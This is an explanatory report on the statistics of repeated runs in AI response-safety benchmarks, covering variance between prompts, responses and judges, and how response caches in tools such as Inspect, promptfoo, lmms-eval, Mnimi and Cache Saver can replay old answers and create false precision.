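# Repeated and cached test runs in AI response-safety benchmarks: repeatability, statistics and reporting

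## What a safety benchmark measures, and what repeating a run can show

A response-safety benchmark is a set of written requests that testers send to an AI language model to measure how often it gives harmful answers. Most of the requests ask for something the model should refuse, such as help with a violent crime. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve categories of hazard, including hate speech and self-harm. HarmBench and AdvBench are academic sets that many researchers reuse. The sets tend to be small. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful prompts and found papers that used as few as 40.

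Developers and outside testers compare the resulting rates between models, and between versions of one model. To interpret a difference, they need to know how much a rate can change when the model hasn't, and the natural way to find out is to run the test again. But a second run may collect new answers to the same prompts, regrade the old answers, or, if the software stores past answers, simply reuse them.

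### From one prompt to a rate

The test program sends each prompt to the model along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word-piece. The program then passes the model's response to a judge, usually another language model with a written rubric, and the judge labels it safe or harmful. The program scores each harmful response as 1 and each safe one as 0, then averages the scores across all prompts.

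Chance affects this process at three points. The benchmark's developers chose these prompts over others that would have served as well. The model generated one of many possible responses. And if the judge is a language model, it may label the same response differently on another pass.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) clearly illustrates the middle one. The study used twenty answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. A tester who asked once would have recorded only one of these labels. The share of these twenty answers rated harmful also depends on the rubric. It is 40% if only full compliance counts, and 85% if partial answers count too.

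Such a tally is meant to estimate the prompt's harm probability, the chance that a newly generated response to it is harmful under stated settings. (Larsen spread the twenty answers over four temperatures, so neither percentage is strictly a harm probability.) A precise estimate requires many answers. If the true probability is 40%, an estimate from twenty answers at one setting has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone.

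Most benchmarks are meant to estimate the harmful-response rate, which is the average harm probability over the prompts. This rate applies to a user who sends one request and reads one answer. For a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the model gives a harmful response, the relevant measure is the any-of-k rate, the share of prompts that get at least one harmful response in k fresh responses. If the responses are independent, a prompt with harm probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of getting at least one, so the any-of-k rate cannot fall as k grows.

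This report uses an invented benchmark as its running example. It has 200 prompts drawn from a large population. The model never responds harmfully to 90% of the prompts in that population, and responds harmfully half the time to the other 10%. The judge makes no errors. The harmful-response rate is therefore 10% × 0.5 = 5%. The any-of-5 rate, which is the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in five tries, is 10% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 9.7%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistook one for the other would be off by a factor of almost two.

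Beyer and colleagues criticize this confusion in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some papers count an attack as successful if any of many responses is harmful, others test only one response, and the success rates then appear side by side. Testing many responses also biases the success rate upward, because each extra response gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

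### How uncertain the rate is

Suppose a tester uses n prompts, draws K fresh responses to each, and has the judge pass M times over each response. The variance of the estimated harmful-response rate (the square of its standard error) is

B/n + W/(nK) + J/(nKM).

B is the variance of the harm probability between prompts. W is the variance between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and J is the variance between verdicts on the same response, averaged over responses. Each new prompt brings a new response and a new verdict, so n divides all three terms. Another response to the same prompt reduces only the W and J terms, and judging the same response again reduces only the J term. B/n therefore shrinks only when new prompts are added.

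Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the first two terms by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The J term applies the same split one level down. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls B "data noise" and W "prediction noise".

In the running example, J is zero, B is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and W is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. With one response per prompt, the variance is (0.0225 + 0.025)/200, which gives a standard error of 1.54 points. With five fresh responses per prompt, the variance is (0.0225 + 0.025/5)/200, which gives a standard error of 1.17 points.

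A hand calculation gives the same numbers. A typical set of 200 prompts contains 20 risky ones, each with a 50% chance of drawing a harmful response, so a run yields about 10 harmful responses, with a standard deviation of 2.2. This is a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points between single-response runs on the same prompts. The set could easily have contained 16 risky prompts, or 24, which adds another 1.06 points of uncertainty. Reruns can't show this second part because they all use the same 200 prompts. The square root of the sum of the two squared figures is the full 1.54 points.

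Run-to-run spread therefore understates the uncertainty of the rate, and common ways of calculating the standard error give too small a figure. If a tester runs the example five times and divides the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, the result is about 0.50 points, but the correct figure is 1.17. Pooling all 1,000 responses as if they were independent gives 0.69. Miller warns against such pooling because several answers to one question are not separate draws from the population of questions. The tester can get the correct standard error by calculating the harmful share for each prompt, taking the standard deviation of those 200 shares, and dividing by √200. This calculation includes both B and W in the right proportions.

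Repeated runs do show how harmful responses are distributed over the prompts. The table compares the running example with two other invented models that have the same 5% rate. Each model is tested on 200 prompts, and an error-free judge scores the responses. Spreads and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Population of prompts | B | W | Spread between single-response runs | Standard error, 1 response per prompt | Standard error, 5 responses per prompt | Any-of-5 rate |
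|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% always draw a harmful response, 95% never | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 5.0% |
| 10% do half the time, 90% never (running example) | 0.0225 | 0.025 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.17 | 9.7% |
| Every prompt does 5% of the time | 0 | 0.0475 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 22.6% |

A tester cannot tell these models apart from a single run, because each gives about 10 harmful responses in 200, with the same standard error. Five runs show the difference if the tester has recorded the verdict for each prompt. The model in the top row fails on the same few prompts every time, while the model in the bottom row fails on different prompts in each run. The developer of the first model has a short list of requests to fix, but the second model has a small chance of failing on any prompt, which a user can exploit by trying repeatedly.

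The score in the top row never changes from run to run, but it is still uncertain by 1.54 points as an estimate for the wider population. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The choice of questions alone moves such a score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better, even if it recurs on every run.

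Since one response per prompt gives 1.54 in every row, a tester with a single run can use the ordinary formula for a proportion. Beyer and colleagues do so for 150 prompts, 75 of which succeed as attacks, and get a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. By the formula above, an interval based on one response per prompt already includes the noise from randomly sampling responses, so their statement that this sampling makes the real uncertainty higher still is not quite right. The interval does not cover their other concern, that real requests differ from the ones in the benchmark.

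Collecting more responses per prompt helps much only while W/K is large relative to B. In the example, five responses instead of one cut the variance by 42%, and infinitely many would cut it by 53%. Adding prompts is more effective. Four hundred prompts with one response each give a standard error of 1.09 points, which is lower than that from 200 prompts with five responses each, and require 400 responses instead of 1,000. Testers often rerun existing prompts instead, presumably because writing good new ones takes human effort and a rerun takes only computing time.

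### What the formula leaves out

Not everyone wants to generalise to a wider population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a publication of the US standards institute NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the broader universe of similar ones. NIST's *New Report* on that work notes that the usual standard error is too large for the fixed set, and that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider universe. If a company has a list of 200 requests that its model must refuse, the B term drops out and 1.12 points is the right figure for a single run of the example. Wang thinks this case is rare, which seems right for safety testing, because few people care about a benchmark's exact wordings for their own sake. However, nobody drew the prompts of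 a real benchmark at random, so the population behind B is an assumption, and a standard error based on it does not cover kinds of request that the prompt-writers never thought of.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a benchmark contains the same request in several phrasings or languages, the 200 prompts carry less information than 200 unrelated ones would. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

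Testers can eliminate W by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next word-piece. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant practice in research on model robustness and object that it can make a model look safer than it is in use. Miller objects on statistical grounds. Suppose that the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, each answered with a single word-piece. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. W falls to zero, but B, which resampling cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average may also shift, in which case the tester has measured a different model from the one people use.

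J covers only the variation in one judge's verdicts under one set of instructions. It does not capture a judge's bias towards "harmful", which shifts every run in the same direction. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that changes in the wording of the judge's prompt moved one model's harmful-response rate from 13.3% to 37.5%. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore adds terms for the choice of judge and of prompt wording. These terms shrink as a tester averages over more judges and more wordings, but not as the number of test items grows. In his analysis of 141 responses to AILuminate prompts, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and repeated calls to the same judge for less than 0.5%.

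Studies outside safety have found similar results. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, to differences between judges when a tester uses one judge and one response. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three judges, so the grading noise came only from inconsistency within each judge. The noise from drawing new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times that grading noise. J is therefore often the smallest source of variation, while the choice of judge may be among the largest, and rerunning a test with the same judge reveals only J.

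### Three things called caching

All of this assumes that K counts responses newly generated by the model. Whether a rerun produces any depends on what the software stores, and engineers use "cache" for three different kinds of store.

A provider's prompt cache stores the intermediate results a model computes while processing a prompt, before it writes anything. The results for the opening stretch of a prompt are the same whenever that stretch recurs, so OpenAI reuses them when a later request begins identically. The model then processes the rest of the prompt and generates a new response. OpenAI switches this on by default for supported models, but its recent ones cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens (word-pieces). A one-line request with no long instructions in front of it is too short to qualify, while a judge's prompt that always starts with the same long rubric may be long enough.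 Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the cache has no effect on how the model generates its output: the response "is identical to what you would get if prompt caching were not used". This does not mean that a repeated request gets the same text back. Testers can therefore leave a prompt cache on to save money and still get a new response to every request.

A semantic cache stores finished answers and reuses them for prompts with similar meanings. It turns each incoming prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of earlier prompts. If one is close enough, the cache returns the old answer and the model does not run (*Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems*, 2025). The old answer may belong to a different question, and *MemBoost* (2026) identifies this "false hit" as the main danger to correctness. *Generative Caching for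 Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test in which no prompt occurred twice and every answer that the semantic cache GPTCache returned from its store was wrong. An exact-match cache correctly returned nothing for the same prompts. Semantic caches are poorly suited to safety benchmarks because the prompts can be so similar. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, consist mainly of prompts with highly repetitive structure. A semantic cache could return one request's refusal in response to a similar request, and the score would then reflect the cache as well as the model.

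A response cache also holds finished answers, but returns one only when a new request matches an old one in every detail that the cache checks. Those details make up the cache key. The cache may be inside the test program, as it is in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), or outside it. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* describes a cache at a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. An identical request gets the stored response at no charge. Different kinds of cache can have similar names. UK AISI's *Caching*, a page of the Inspect manual, describes a "cache" option, which returns stored responses, and a "cache-prompt" option, which controls the provider's store of computation.

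Stored responses are useful when a tester is still adjusting the judge, because with the same answers each time, any change in the score comes from the judge. Regrading them is also a sound way to measure J, but they add nothing to K. If a response cache supplies every answer in a rerun of the example, the spread of 1.12 points falls to zero while the standard error stays at 1.54.

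## Inspect: when a second run returns the first run's answers

If a tester has switched on Inspect's response cache, a second run of a benchmark can return the first run's answers without the model generating anything. The cache is off by default. UK AISI offers it as a way to save time and money.

Before each call to the model, Inspect looks for a stored response with a matching cache key. The key consists of the model's name and web address, the full message history, the epoch number, the generation settings (such as temperature) and the tools the model may use. If the tester changes one word of the prompt or raises the temperature from 0.7 to 0.8, the model generates a new response. Stored responses expire after one week by default, but the tester can set any period from seconds upward or choose that they never expire.

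The key includes the epoch number, even though the model never receives it. An epoch is one pass through all the prompts within an evaluation, and Inspect includes its number so that each pass gets its own responses. The key doesn't identify the run as a whole, so whether a repeated test produces new answers depends on whether the tester requests the repeats as epochs within one run or as separate runs.

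### Five epochs, five runs, and one answer used five times

Suppose the cache is on but empty in the running example of 200 prompts, and the tester asks for five epochs in a single evaluation. The requests for a given prompt differ in their epoch number, so none of them matches a stored response. Inspect calls the model 1,000 times and stores five new responses for each prompt. The standard error is 1.17 points, the same as without a cache.

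The next day the tester runs the same command again. Each request matches the stored response for the same prompt and epoch, so all 1,000 responses come from the disk and the score is exactly the same. If a tester instead runs a one-epoch evaluation five times in a week, every run consists of epoch 1, so the last four runs replay the first and the tester has one response per prompt instead of five. A tester who follows the five-epoch evaluation with a ten-epoch one gets five old responses and five new ones for each prompt.

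The setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch number from the cache key, so the five requests for a prompt are identical. Inspect then reuses the first response for all five epochs, if it has stored that response before sending the other requests. In that case, the log contains 1,000 verdicts on 200 responses.

Even with the default setting, epochs stay separate only if the software works as described. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October 2025 fix that made every model call use the current epoch in the cache. This implies that some calls in earlier versions may have used the wrong one.

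Inspect can also reuse answers when the response cache is off. Testers can group evaluations into an evaluation set, which keeps its logs in one folder. If they start the same set again, Inspect reuses the log of any task that has already finished. Turning off the cache is therefore not enough to get a second sample from an evaluation set.

### How copies produce false precision

With `per_epoch=False`, each prompt in the example gets either five harmful verdicts or none. The estimated rate and its standard error, 1.54 points, are the same as they would be with a single epoch. A tester who treats the 1,000 verdicts as independent gets a standard error of 0.69 points instead. For an observed rate of 5%, this narrows the 95% interval from 2.0–8.0% to 3.6–6.4%.

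This narrower interval contains the true rate only about 62% of the time. Counting each response k times divides the apparent standard error by √k but doesn't change the real one, so the tester can make the result look as precise as they like. With twenty copies of each response, the apparent standard error is 0.34 points, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about a third of the time.

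The per-prompt method from the previous section gives the right standard error, 1.54 points, even when the second run's answers are copies of the first's. Inspect normally uses this method, combining the epochs into one score per prompt before it computes any statistics. In September 2025 UK AISI added an option to skip that step, and in August 2026 it added a confidence interval that can treat related scores as a cluster. False precision is therefore most likely when a tester skips the averaging, or exports the individual verdicts and analyses them elsewhere.

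Correcting the standard error does not correct the other conclusions that people draw from repeated runs. Five fresh responses per prompt would expose about 19 of the roughly 20 risky prompts in the example. Five copies of one response expose only about 10, and these appear to fail every time. The any-of-5 rate is then 5% instead of 9.7%, and the data look the same as data from a model that always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest. A developer who fixed only those 10 prompts would leave the other 10 or so unfixed.

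The spread between runs also depends on whether the cache holds the judge's verdicts. Since June 2026, a cache setting for a whole task has applied to all the models in it, which would include a judge model. The judge's input contains the response it grades, so the same response retrieves the same stored verdict, and the spread between replayed runs is zero. If the judge runs without a cache, the scores may differ slightly. This variation comes only from the judge, but it can give the impression that the test really ran again.

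Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*. They describe Runway, their tool for measuring speed, which the software company MasterControl uses to compare ways of running language models. Runway measures each combination of model, serving software, hardware and workload (a "cell") once and stores the result. They write that a cell "has exactly one independent measurement" unless the user turns off the cache. They therefore give no confidence intervals and treat small differences as indicative only.

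Akre and colleagues found that a newer type of server generally outperformed an older one across 80 cells, but was slower in one. They say they cannot tell from a single measurement whether this slowdown is real. Rerunning the command would have returned the same cached number, which a careless reader could have taken for confirmation. The team plans to add an option that bypasses the cache and measures each cell several times.

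### Changes that the key does not register

A cache returns wrong answers when something that affects the response has changed but the key has not. The most obvious risk is the model name, because many names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. UK AISI gives the example of "gpt-5.5", which may refer to different versions as OpenAI releases updates. Suppose a tester runs a benchmark on Monday, the provider updates the model on Wednesday, and the tester reruns the benchmark on Thursday to see whether the update made the model less safe. The cache returns Monday's answers, so the test shows no change. UK AISI recommends using a version's full name, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Testing a new version then requires a new name, which changes the key.

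Some tools leave more out of the key. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* documents two caches in a program for testing models that handle images as well as text. The older one keeps a folder for each model and identifies each stored answer only by the task's name and the prompt's ID. By that description, a tester who raises the temperature, or rewrites a prompt under the same ID, still gets the old answer. The manual's example uses a model called "grok-2-latest", which is an alias, judging by its name, and gives no expiry period. The cache could therefore keep returning an old version's answers until someone deleted the files.

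The newer cache adds the generation settings and a fingerprint of the task's configuration to its key, so changing either produces new responses. But for generated answers, the key still contains the prompt's ID and not its text, so an edit to the dataset could go unnoticed. Inspect avoids this problem because its key contains the full message history. However, its documented key does not contain the benchmark's name, so a request that appears in two benchmarks can get the same stored response in both.

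Runway has a similar gap by design. It records the user's configuration of the serving software but does not compare it with the stored record, so users who change the configuration have to give the run a new experiment name or they get the old numbers. This matters because a single setting raised throughput by a factor of 2.55 in one of the company's tests. Akre and colleagues state the general rule that anything that changes a result must also change either where the cache looks for the result or the fingerprint the cache checks. Their own tool follows this rule only if the user supplies a new name.

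A key can also be too strict. Until September 2026, Inspect called the model again if the tester had changed only the time limit for each attempt or the provider's prompt-cache setting, although neither affects the answer. A tester who relied on stored responses could therefore have received new ones.

### Blocked and empty answers

An empty response contains nothing harmful, so a judge will probably label it safe. If a fault at the provider produces empty responses to 20 of the 200 prompts in the example, the expected score falls from 5% to 4.5%. If the cache stores those empty responses, the score stays too low in every rerun until they expire.

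The newer lmms-eval cache rejects empty responses for this reason. Another testing program, promptfoo, stores neither empty responses nor errors, according to the *Caching* page of its manual. UK AISI's page on caching describes no check for empty responses. Since September 2026, several of Inspect's text-matching scorers have marked empty answers with the reason "no_response", which lets testers find them but doesn't change the scores.

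Inspect used to store answers that a provider's content filter had blocked. This defeated an option to retry blocked requests, because each retry returned the stored refusal. A prompt could therefore seem to have been refused several times when the provider had blocked it once. UK AISI stopped Inspect from storing these answers in August 2026.

That fix is right for retries, but it biases the results when a tester repeats a whole evaluation, because each run retries the blocked prompts and reuses the harmful answers from earlier runs. Suppose every risky prompt in the example draws a harmful response half the time and a block the other half. The first run gives a rate of 5%. In the second, the harmful responses come from the cache and half of the blocked prompts now draw harmful responses, so the expected rate rises to 7.5%. By the fifth run it is 9.7%, which is the any-of-5 rate. The model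 therefore seems to get less safe with each run, although it hasn't changed.

The same bias can occur in any cache that leaves out some outcomes, if those outcomes are mostly safe. It may be small where blocks are rare or where the filter always blocks the same prompts. But the category of blocked responses is growing in Inspect. Since September 2026 it has included some safety refusals from xAI's Grok models, which a safety benchmark is supposed to count and which previously made the test of that prompt fail.

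### Expiry settings that did not work

When a cache expires too early, the tester makes the opposite mistake and takes new answers for old ones. Inspect lets testers keep responses forever by setting the expiry to "None". Until a fix on 28 October 2026, however, evaluation sets could ignore this setting if the tester had applied it as an override, and use the one-week default instead. In a related fault, Inspect wrongly read a "None" setting back from a log as a one-week expiry.

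Suppose a tester wants to compare two versions of the judge's instructions on the same stored responses and runs the second version ten days after the first. If the responses have expired, the model generates new ones, and the score changes because of both the new responses and the new instructions. In the running example, chance differences between the two sets of responses typically move the score by about 1.6 points (1.12 × √2), which the tester would attribute to the new instructions.

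Runway's "only-cache" option treats any missing result as an error, so a replay either uses stored results throughout or stops.

### How the tools differ

Among the programs that test answers, lmms-eval's newer cache takes the most cautious approach to randomness. It stores a response only if the settings are supposed to make the model deterministic. If the temperature is above zero, every request goes to the model, both within a run and in a rerun. At temperature zero, it replays stored answers, assuming the model would give the same ones again. Akre and colleagues note that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, so this assumption is not entirely safe.

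promptfoo treats repeats much as Inspect does. If the tester asks for five repeats, each has its own section of the cache, and running the command again replays all five. The difference is that promptfoo's cache is on by default and lasts for 14 days. A tester who has never read about it can therefore repeat an evaluation every day for a week and get a perfectly stable score. The manual advises turning off the cache when every run should make fresh calls.

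Hugging Face's *Caching System* describes automatic caching in lighteval, a program for testing language models. lighteval starts a new cache when the model's weights, configuration or generation settings change. Hugging Face writes that this keeps cached results "always consistent with your current model setup". However, a second run under an unchanged setup gives the same predictions, so it is not independent of the first.

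| Tool | When the cache is on | Repeats within one run | Same run again | Default expiry | What the cache leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | When the tester sets it | New response for each epoch | Old responses | 1 week | Answers blocked by a content filter |
| promptfoo | By default | New response for each repeat | Old responses | 14 days | Errors and empty responses |
| lmms-eval (newer cache) | When the tester sets it | New responses if temperature is above zero | New responses if temperature is above zero | None stated | All responses at temperatures above zero; empty responses |
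| lighteval | Automatically in built-in model classes | Not stated | Old responses | None stated | Not stated |

### When stored answers are the better choice

Storing answers is still useful. In the example, a developer who runs five epochs ten times while correcting a mistake in the scoring code would pay for 10,000 responses without a cache and 1,000 with one. Having two judges grade the same stored answers also removes the 1.6 points of chance variation, so a one-point difference between the judges becomes visible.

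Resuming an interrupted evaluation is another sound use, because each prompt still gets its own response. So is extending a benchmark. Since September 2026, Inspect has been able to add prompts to a finished task in an evaluation set and run only the new ones, keeping the earlier results, as long as the prompts have stable IDs. Doubling the example benchmark to 400 prompts would then take only 200 new responses.

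Stored results are also useful for audits. MasterControl's customers work in regulated industries such as drug manufacturing, where a company may have to show why it chose a system. Runway's store serves as both cache and audit record, and can reproduce a report without running the model. lmms-eval separates the two functions. Its log keeps every response, including those at temperatures above zero, while its cache reuses only those it classifies as deterministic. This arrangement seems better for safety testing because it preserves the evidence without counting an old answer as a new one.

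Testers who use Inspect can often get the same benefit from its ordinary logs. A separate command rescores the responses in a log, and since June 2026 it has let the tester choose a different judge model. Rescoring is hard to confuse with a new run because the tester has to request it explicitly.

The simplest way to get new responses is to leave the cache off. A tester who has already used it can delete the stored responses with the "clear" command. UK AISI's *inspect cache* also lists a "prune" command, but this removes only expired entries, so a repeat run can still return any answers that haven't expired. Testers can also add their own labels to the cache key. If each run has a different label, its responses are new the first time and remain available for replay.

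## Mnimi: storing many independent answers and replaying them

Inspect keeps repeated answers separate by including the epoch number in its cache key. Mnimi, a cache design from Peking University, instead keeps a growing list of answers for each prompt. For each part of a program, the programmer decides whether a request starts again at the top of the list or takes the next unused answer. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents Mnimi for software that writes and repairs programs, but it would also suit a safety benchmark.

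Mnimi addresses a fault in ordinary caches. The cache in LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models, stores only one answer per prompt. This breaks any measure that needs independent answers, such as Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs works. Pass@k is the any-of-k rate with working programs in place of harmful responses. If all k programs are copies of one, Pass@k falls to the success rate of a single try, just as the any-of-5 rate did with five copies of one response. Retries also fail, because software that resends the same prompt after a failed attempt gets the same answer back.

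A simple remedy is to store a list of independent answers and replay it in every run. Dai and colleagues object that this prevents the program from reusing an answer within a run, even where reuse would be harmless, and that a small change to the code can disrupt the order of the replayed answers.

### Starting again or moving on

Mnimi offers two kinds of model reference, Repeatable and Independent. The paper demonstrates them with the prompt "Choose a number between 1 and 1000." Without a cache, two calls return 92 and 747, and the program stores neither.

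A Repeatable reference starts every call at the first stored answer. The store is initially empty, so the first call goes to the model, which returns 131. The second call requests two numbers. It gets 131 from the store and a new number, 561, from the model.

An Independent reference keeps its place in the list, so each call takes the next unused answer. In the example, it reads from the same store, and its first call for two numbers returns 131 and 561. By the second call for two numbers, the list has run out, so the model generates 452 and 980 and Mnimi adds them to the store.

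The Independent reference therefore began with two numbers that the program had already received through the Repeatable one. Its answers are independent of each other, but not of everything the program did earlier. If a tester adjusts a judge's rubric on stored responses and then evaluates the rubric through a new Independent reference, the evaluation begins with the same responses used for the adjustment.

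Independent answers can also be identical by chance. If a model refuses a request five times in the same words, the refusals still count as five observations, as long as the model generated each one separately.

Mnimi can keep the store on disk, which makes an exact replay possible. When the program restarts, an Independent reference goes back to the top of the list and returns the same answers in the same order.

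Programmers can also stack the references. In a longer example, Alice plays a guessing game, then Bob plays, then Alice plays again. Each game has three rounds, and the first and third rounds use the same interval, 1 to 1000. The rules might require the same number whenever an interval recurs within a game, but a new number in the next game. To get this, the programmer puts a temporary Repeatable layer for each game on top of an Independent layer, with the disk store underneath. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the same stored answers.

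| Rule | Game 1 (Alice) | Game 2 (Bob) | Game 3 (Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable throughout | 2, 1393, 2 | 297, 1740, 297 | 2, 1393, 2 |
| Independent throughout | 2, 1393, 68 | 297, 1740, 573 | 109, 1002, 12 |
| Repeatable within a game, Independent between games | 2, 1393, 2 | 297, 1740, 297 | 68, 1002, 68 |
| Cache Saver, one namespace per game | 2, 1393, 68 | 297, 1740, 573 | 2, 1393, 68 |

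### Cache Saver's namespaces

The last row of the table uses an earlier design, *Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025). It also stores a list of answers for each prompt, but controls reuse through namespaces, which are labels that the programmer gives to experiments. The software counts how many answers each namespace has used and never returns the same stored answer twice within a namespace, but every new namespace starts at the top of the list.

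Suppose one namespace requests three answers to a prompt and another requests two. The model generates three, and the second namespace gets the first two. A third namespace that requests four gets those three and a new one.

The overlap is deliberate, so that two search methods that reach the same step of a puzzle get the same suggestions from the model, and a difference in their results reflects the methods more than luck. However, Dai and colleagues point out that namespaces can't be used to specify "repeat within a game, renew between games". With one namespace per game, as the table shows, Alice gets different numbers within a game and the same numbers again in her next game, which is the reverse of what the rules require.

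Cache Saver's namespaces could easily mislead a safety tester. A new namespace returns the old responses, whereas a new label in Inspect's cache key produces new ones. The sample code on Cache Saver's page in PyPI, the main index of Python packages, runs an experiment twice under different namespaces and checks that the results are identical. A tester who runs a benchmark five times under five namespaces therefore gets only one response per prompt, while one who requests five responses within a single namespace gets five.

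Potamitis and colleagues tested five reasoning methods ten times each, with and without the cache. The cache cut costs by about 25% on average, and the quality of the results was statistically indistinguishable. This is weak evidence that the answers were independent, because copied answers would not change the expected average either. Quality was also indistinguishable with smaller namespaces, which save more money but depart from the setting the researchers call statistically correct. The better argument for independence within a namespace is that the counter prevents answers from being reused there.

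### A safety test built on Mnimi

Mnimi is easy to apply to the running example of 200 prompts, although Dai and colleagues did not try it on a safety benchmark. The tester collects five responses per prompt through an Independent reference backed by a disk store. This gives 1,000 new responses and a standard error of 1.17 points, the same as five epochs in Inspect.

Each judge then reads the responses through a Repeatable reference, so both judges start at the first stored response and grade the same 1,000 texts. Later experiments in this report freeze responses in this way to study judges. Sharing responses doesn't make the estimated rate of harmful responses more certain. If the sample contains too many harmful responses, both judges' rates will be too high, and their agreement is no evidence against this.

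An auditor can reproduce the score exactly only if the judge has its own store, because the judge's verdicts can vary too. Two identical refusals of the same request give the judge identical input, so a Repeatable reference returns one stored verdict for both. A tester who wants to measure the variance between verdicts (J) therefore needs an Independent reference to the judge.

An auditor with a copy of both stores can run the same code and get the same score without paying for any calls. The tester can also extend the sample later. Going from five responses per prompt to ten takes 1,000 new responses instead of 2,000, although in this example it lowers the standard error only from 1.17 to 1.12 points.

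### What replay saves

Dai and colleagues ran their test with SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous descriptions of programming tasks. SpecFix has a model write 20 programs and 10 tests from a description. If the programs behave differently, the description is probably ambiguous, and SpecFix requests a rewrite. It keeps a rewrite only if the score improves, and makes up to three attempts.

The rewrites need an Independent reference because, when SpecFix discards a rewrite, its next request is identical to the last, and a one-answer cache would return the rewrite that had just failed. The scoring uses a Repeatable reference, so the same description always gets the same programs and tests. This makes a score stable but not more accurate, because a description that scored well by chance on its first 20 programs keeps that score.

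The team ran SpecFix on 100 programming tasks with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini at temperature 1.0. The first run cost $1.10, and replaying it cost nothing. When they raised the number of programs per description from 20 to 40, the run cost $0.84 with the stored answers and $1.68 without a cache. When they instead raised the number of tests from 10 to 20, the run cost $0.11 with the stored answers and $1.36 without. Each configuration ran only once, and SpecFix can take a different path each time, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The team measured tokens, time and cost, but not whether the answers were independent. Independence depends on Mnimi's design and on the provider generating each new answer independently.

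Savings are larger when only the scoring changes. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a program for evaluations with very large numbers of prompts. An initial run on 50,000 prompts cost $127.50, and three rounds of changes to the metrics then reused the stored answers at no cost. Generating new answers each time would have brought the total to $510. That is exactly four times the cost of the initial run, so it appears to have been calculated rather than measured in a separate experiment.

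A safety benchmark would usually save less. The three later rounds called no models, so they can't have included a new language-model judge. In the running example, testing a new rubric on the stored responses saves 1,000 calls to the tested model but still requires 1,000 calls to the judge.

Mitra's program has a replay mode that, like Runway's, stops if an answer is missing. Mnimi, as described, requests a new answer from the model instead, so an auditor using Mnimi should first cut off access to the model. But the cache key in Mitra's program contains only the prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum length. Without a sample number, the program can store only one answer for each combination of prompt and settings, not the five that the example needs. The program also reports confidence intervals and significance tests, but these can't make up for the missing answers.

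### Reproducing a calculation and replicating a result

An auditor can reproduce a result by replaying stored answers, since the same data and code should give the same number. Replicating it requires collecting new data to see whether the finding holds. Dai and colleagues say caching can help with the "replication crisis" in computer science because rerunning whole experiments is expensive. Their cache makes reproduction almost free, but replication still needs new answers, which cost as much as before.

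Suppose the tester's five-response run of the example gives 6.5%, when the true rate is 5%. The auditor will get 6.5% every time they replay it. If the auditor instead collects new responses to the same prompts, the result will vary. The difference between two such runs on an unchanged model has a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points (0.50 × √2), so a gap of more than about 1.4 points would suggest a cause other than chance. If the auditor also wrote 200 new prompts of the same kind, the gap could reach about 3.2 points by chance.

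Replay is still useful for finding arithmetic mistakes, missing responses and scoring code that doesn't match the published description. But it can't reveal that a tester ran the benchmark five times and released only the store with the lowest score, because replaying that store would reproduce its score exactly. In the example, with one response per prompt, the lowest of five runs is on average about 1.3 points below the mean of such runs.

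Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) released a store of this kind with *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*. They tested whether a small classifier could help a language model choose medical papers for a review. They kept the model's answers so that retiring the model would not invalidate the results, and anyone can replay their 600 runs in under an hour without an OpenAI account. Once OpenAI withdraws the model, people will still be able to check the published numbers, but nobody will be able to draw new answers to see whether the results were typical.

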